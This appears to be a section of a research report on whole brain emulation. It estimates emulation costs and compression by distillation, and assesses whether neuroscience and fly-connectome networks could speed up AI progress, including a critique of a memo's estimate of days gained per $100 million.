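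### How a stall would change the comparison

If language models stopped improving, agents would remain cheap assistants and people would still do the harder half of the work. An emulation would then compete mainly with living researchers, and at 2026 prices it would still cost 40 to 200 times as much as they do. At $8,000 an hour, a year of ordinary working hours would cost about $17 million, so an employer would pay for it only if the emulated researcher's work was worth that much and nobody cheaper could do it.

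A stall might make chips cheaper, since AI companies would need fewer of them. But even at top speed, an emulation would match the cost of a $200 researcher only if chips cost 5 cents per hour. Electricity alone for an H100 costs about that much, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Emulations would therefore need better hardware, not just a surplus of old chips.

Thirteen years of progress might provide it. Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, so suppose that the cost of the whole system falls as fast as memory has been getting faster, by a factor of 1.6 every two years. By the end of 2039 it would have fallen about 21-fold:

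$40,000 ÷ 21 = about $1,900 an hour, or $380 per hour of thought at top speed

The budget of $17.5 billion a year would then run about 1,060 copies, which could do the work of about 22,000 people. With 5,000 existing researchers and λ at 0.5, research would go 2.3 times as fast. This best case assumes the optimistic chip count, the highest speed, no sleep, and enough computing power left over for experiments. If each emulation needed 130,000 chips, ran at real time and slept, the same budget would supply the work of about 460 people, and research would go 4 to 5% faster.

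Hardware may also improve more slowly in a stall. AI companies buy most of the advanced chips, and their spending pays for much of the progress in memory and links. A collapse in demand for AI would lower the price of existing chips but could delay better ones.

### Compressing an emulation into a cheaper network

Developers could try to avoid most of the cost by training a smaller neural network to reproduce the emulation's outputs, a method called distillation. The result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, but that may not matter for research.

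Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's abilities is roughly a thousandth of what an emulation requires. If distillation achieved that whole reduction, and memory shrank as much as arithmetic, an hour would cost $40 instead of $40,000. Nobody knows how much of the reduction is achievable, because distillation would have to automatically find the efficient software that Carlsmith assumes.

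The emulation's speech alone would be far too expensive a source of training data for the smaller network. A person who talked at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would produce about 53 million words in a year. Running the emulation in real time for a year would cost $350 million, or almost $7 a word, and language models train on trillions of words. The emulation's internal activity is a far richer source, with about 86 billion spikes per second if each neuron fires once a second. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train a small network to replace each region and then join the networks together.

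Distillation would probably work best for short stretches of behaviour, such as a person's next few seconds of response. A researcher also has to learn from failed experiments and change their mind over months. To teach a network to do this, developers might have to run the original emulation for months or years of its own time, repeatedly and under different conditions. Small errors in imitation could also accumulate over a long project.

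Compression could therefore close the cost gap with people, but it can start only after a full emulation exists, which leaves little or no time before the end of 2039. It is less likely to close the gap with AI, because a compressed emulation would keep many of the brain's inefficiencies, including the circuits for controlling a body, while developers can design and train an AI system for research alone.

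### Which emulations could do research

All these figures assume a personal emulation that learns. A frozen one could not carry out a project, however many copies ran. At $40,000 an hour, five minutes of its advice would cost about $3,300.

A generic emulation would need an education. If it had to begin with childhood and took 20 years to reach the level of a new researcher, its education would take four years at five times real time and cost about $1.4 billion. An emulation that first ran at the end of 2039 would then not start research until the end of 2043. If it somehow began with the knowledge of a school-leaver, eight years of university would take 19 months and cost about $560 million. The operators would have to pay only once, since they could copy the graduate, but they could not be sure that the first student would be any good at research.

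Even a personal emulation might disappoint, because if it ran at five times real time, any errors in its update rules would build up five times as fast. An employer would want to watch it work for a long time before relying on its judgement.

Using people this way also raises moral objections. The scan is fatal, so the project would need outstanding researchers who are willing to die for it, perhaps because they are already terminally ill. If emulations are conscious, each copy may have its own claim to consent, rest and continued existence, and restoring an earlier save could amount to ending someone's life. A faulty emulation might suffer without being able to say so. Distillation would be open to the further objection that developers were running a person for years to produce training data. Giving the copies ordinary employment rights would reduce their output. If they worked 40 hours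 a week by the outside clock, 50 copies at five times real time would do the work of 250 people instead of 1,050.

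## Findings about the brain as a source of AI methods

Work towards an emulation could also speed up AI by supplying ideas, long before any emulation runs. Brains learn from far less data than language models do. Even someone surrounded by speech all day would have heard only about a billion words by the age of 20, while language models train on trillions. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, compared with about 700 for one H100 chip. If researchers learned how brains do this, AI companies could build the method into their systems instead of paying $40,000 an hour for an emulated researcher.

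Investors are already backing this idea. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Flourish, a startup founded by the former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, has its own neuroscience laboratory. The company hopes to develop AI models that use less than a tenth as much power as today's.

### Why partial success could be enough

An opponent of brain emulation research has made the most detailed case that it would speed up AI, in an essay on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The author argues that the research does net harm because it would probably advance AI without ever producing a human emulation.

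An emulation that thinks like a person needs whatever makes human brains so capable, including how neurons respond, synapses change and regions work together. Some of these are much harder to measure than others, so researchers will work out some of them years earlier. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might give AI developers something to use. They could fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning and train the combination until it performed well, without caring whether it resembled a human brain. An emulation project that did the same would lose the resemblance it was trying to achieve.

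In the author's example, one team emulates a mouse as a step towards emulating a human, and another group could then enlarge the emulated cortex and train it on useful tasks. On the optimistic schedule, a mouse emulation that learns would exist by 2033, so this route could affect AI even if nobody had emulated a human by the end of 2039.

Steven Byrnes largely agrees, but makes an exception for wiring maps. He argues that a map of the cortex mostly records what a brain has already learned and reveals little about the algorithm that learned it. Neuroscientists have also studied the mouse cortex for decades, so he expects a complete map to add little that AI developers could use. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so he thinks the dangerous discovery would be how a brain works out something new.

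Another commenter points out that researchers can read every value inside a language model and still have no theory of why it is intelligent, so they might learn no more from a copied brain. The essay's author replies that developers could enlarge and train a copied component without understanding it. The same commenter adds that AI companies are already advancing quickly, which would make any leaked findings less important. That objection does not apply if language models have stalled.

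Wiring maps are improving faster than any other part of emulation research, but if Byrnes is right, AI developers would gain more from the update rules than from the maps. Researchers do not yet know how to measure those rules across a brain.

### What neuroscience has contributed so far

Five methods come up most often in arguments about what AI owes to the brain.

| Method | Introduced | Role of neuroscience |
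|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | 1943 | Supplied the idea |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | Supplied the layout, but not the main simplification |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1988 | Confirmed it later |
| Experience replay | 1992 | Mostly confirmed it later |
| Attention | 2014 | Little or none |

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simplified neurons could perform logical operations. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned to recognise patterns. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) lists the perceptron among the ways the brain inspired machine learning. Neuroscience also influenced the digital computer. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann cited only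 one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience, in his 1945 description of the computer's architecture.

A convolutional network detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image by reusing one set of connection strengths at every position. Kunihiko Fukushima based the first version on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex, and Yann LeCun and colleagues made the approach practical in 1989. But the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman pointed out in 2024 that this reuse contradicts the recordings, in which the area of the visual field that each cell responded to varied in layout and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees. The reuse also made the method practical, because the network had far fewer connection strengths to learn.

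The fly brain does contain something closer to a convolutional network. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as a regular grid of repeated columns that closely matches the design of such a network. Researchers established this decades after engineers had built convolutional networks, and they used convolutional networks to reconstruct the fly's wiring.

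Temporal-difference learning lets a program improve its predictions of reward before it knows the final outcome. After each step it makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

where *V(s)* is the reward it expects from situation *s*, *r* is the reward it has just received and *s′* is the new situation. The number α sets how quickly it learns, and γ how much it values later rewards. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. Richard Sutton published the method in 1988, and in 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked the error to signals from dopamine neurons. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* therefore treats the match as a convergence, and traces reinforcement learning to control theory and dynamic programming.

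Psychology influenced Sutton more than neuroscience did, because he and Andrew Barto were also trying to explain how animals learn. But Gershman doubts that the animal data led them to the algorithm. Sutton and Barto had largely the same data in 1981 but found the algorithm only after years of clarifying the mathematical problem.

Experience replay stores a program's past experiences and trains the program on them again. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of rats' brains replaying recent activity during sleep. DeepMind later used it in a system that learned to play Atari games, and called it biologically inspired. Findings about the brain may have encouraged developers to adopt replay, but given the dates, they are unlikely to be the source of the original method.

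Attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the next step, became the basis of the transformer in 2017. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* finds that transformer attention did not come from the brain's attention circuits. The Transmitter article calls transformers strikingly unlike brains because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

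### Two readings of the record

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and colleagues argued in 2017 that understanding brains better could play "a vital role in building intelligent machines". In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that combines the two fields. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists data efficiency, energy efficiency and flexibility as abilities that AI still lacks. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends giving large AI models a way to learn from the consequences of their actions, a memory for particular events and a structure that builds complex ideas from simpler parts.

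Gershman concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. He argues that researchers cannot read a computational principle directly off a brain recording, because they need a theory to know what to look for. Neuroscientists took many of their theories from other fields, including information theory and statistical mechanics. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) adds five machine learning topics that neuroscientists could learn from, such as attention and scaling laws. Gershman does see a smaller role for neuroscience. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses a method engineers have already invented, this suggests that the engineers are on the right track.

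The history supports Gershman's view, since the two clearest contributions date from before 1990. But this history may be a poor guide to what a successful emulation project would find. The essay's author accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have been able to measure.

The MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) project is a partial test of that explanation. In slides published by the National Academies, a researcher who worked on the project says it did not have a bigger impact on AI because engineers do not seem to need a deep understanding of intelligence, and mostly need more data and computing power. Ideas from neuroscience are cheap to test on a computer, but the researcher questions whether expensive experiments, which emulation depends on, are worth funding as a way to advance AI. The researcher's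 explanation would be less convincing if more data and computing power had stopped improving AI.

### AI systems built from fly wiring

A more direct test is to build an AI system from a connectome and measure whether the wiring helps. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) turned a male fly's wiring map into an artificial network with 166,700 units and 25.6 million connections. The map determined which units were connected, and the network learned the strength of each connection during training. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the connections while preserving how many inputs and outputs each unit had.

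They trained one copy to add numbers with totals up to 100 and tested it on sums it had not seen. Another copy learned to describe pairs of sensations on the fly's legs, such as a strong pressure on one leg followed by a weak movement on another. In the test, it had to match a pair, and the same pair in reverse order, to the right descriptions. Random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fly connectome to control a simulated fly's body. They measured how far the fly's direction was from the target while it walked and turned.

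| Test | Fly wiring | Shuffled wiring | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, correct answers | 92.8% | 67.9% | Not reported |
| Scene descriptions, correct matches | 61.6% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Sharpest turn, average error | 8.3° | 13.6° | 13.9° |

These are real gains over shuffled wiring. In a further test of the language task, Cho and colleagues tried 20 other shuffled networks, and none scored as high as the fly's wiring. But shuffling also cut the share of connections that have a partner running in the opposite direction from about 30% to about 0.5%. If these two-way connections explain the gain, developers could add them to any network without mapping a brain.

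The comparisons with ordinary networks are less impressive. The ordinary network in the language task scored below chance, so it had barely learned the task. In the walking experiment, Jin and colleagues first trained their system to imitate an ordinary network that could already control the body. A fly's wiring should also be unusually well suited to controlling a fly's body.

Other results are weaker or negative. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared a network based on the fly's visual system with a randomly wired one. The fly-based network had no advantage when both started from the same random settings. It had appeared to learn faster in an earlier test, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps, but both networks in that test had started with settings already trained on the fly's wiring. Dhiman also found no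 advantage over shuffled wiring, although the shuffle left at least two-thirds of the connections unchanged. All these comparisons stopped after ten training steps, so they don't show whether the wiring would help later.

*Biological Processing Units* (2025) reports that the unmodified wiring of a fly larva's brain can be used to recognize images and solve chess puzzles. This shows that the wiring is versatile, but not necessarily efficient. The image networks in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026), which are based on the fly's visual system, need more operations than ResNet18, a standard image network. Training one of them first on handwritten digits lowered its accuracy on a later task by 0.41 percentage points, while the same training helped two simpler networks.

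Developers could use recordings of brain activity instead of wiring, and *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on human brain data. The gains in the table all come from wiring. They give the partial-success argument some support, because the researchers took one part of a brain and used machine learning for the rest. But both systems learned by standard training methods, so the results don't show how a fly learns from little data.

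### What $100 million of emulation research might add

The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. It multiplies two shares:

acceleration = neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million ÷ annual spending on relevant neuroscience)

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
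| $100 million as a share of annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Days gained | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The central case gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The result depends most on neuroscience's share of AI progress, because that share varies tenfold between the low and high cases while the other input only doubles.

The 3% is a judgement based partly on a list of 20 major advances in AI. The memo finds a strong influence from neuroscience in two, a weak influence in five and none in the other 13. The most recent strong case is from 1989 and the most recent weak one from 2014. The memo uses this record to put neuroscience's share at 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. It also compares annual spending of $2 billion to $4 billion on relevant neuroscience with $100 billion to $200 billion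 on AI research, which suggests a share of about 2%. The 3% is an average over these possibilities, and the memo gives zero as the most likely single value.

An AI model drafted the appendix that contains this estimate, and the appendix has some inconsistencies. Its table gives the gain "per year of AI timeline", but its derivation shows that the length of the timeline cancels out. A single payment of $100 million would therefore bring AI forward by about 0.8 days in total. A gain of 0.8 days per year would require spending $100 million every year.

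The spending figures are also inconsistent. The second share is based on $1 billion to $2 billion a year for relevant neuroscience, which is half the amount in the spending comparison. The memo's main text gives $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience. Using $0.5 billion would raise the central estimate to 2.2 days, and using $3 billion would lower it to 0.4 days.

The memo also considers a single large breakthrough instead of steady contributions. It supposes a 20% chance per decade that AI hits a wall and neuroscience supplies the missing insight, bringing progress forward by five years:

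0.20 × 5 years = 1 year per decade, or 10%

0.10 × 0.07 × 365 = 2.6 days for $100 million

The memo calls the 20% generous, but the calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to produce the breakthrough than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. This may underestimate the chance for a project aimed at the brain's learning rules. Each percentage point added to the chance of a five-year advance is worth about 18 days, and under the memo's method $100 million adds only 0.14 points.

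A larger programme to emulate a fly or fish and then a mouse would cost a total of $1.1 billion by Schons's estimates. By the memo's method, spending that much would bring AI forward by about eight days in the central case, or four weeks if the chance of a breakthrough is included.

The gain would be greater if language models had already stalled, because the 20% allows for the chance that they never stall. If the chance of a stall were 40%, for example, the chance of a breakthrough given a stall would be 50% per decade. The same $1.1 billion would then gain about ten weeks.
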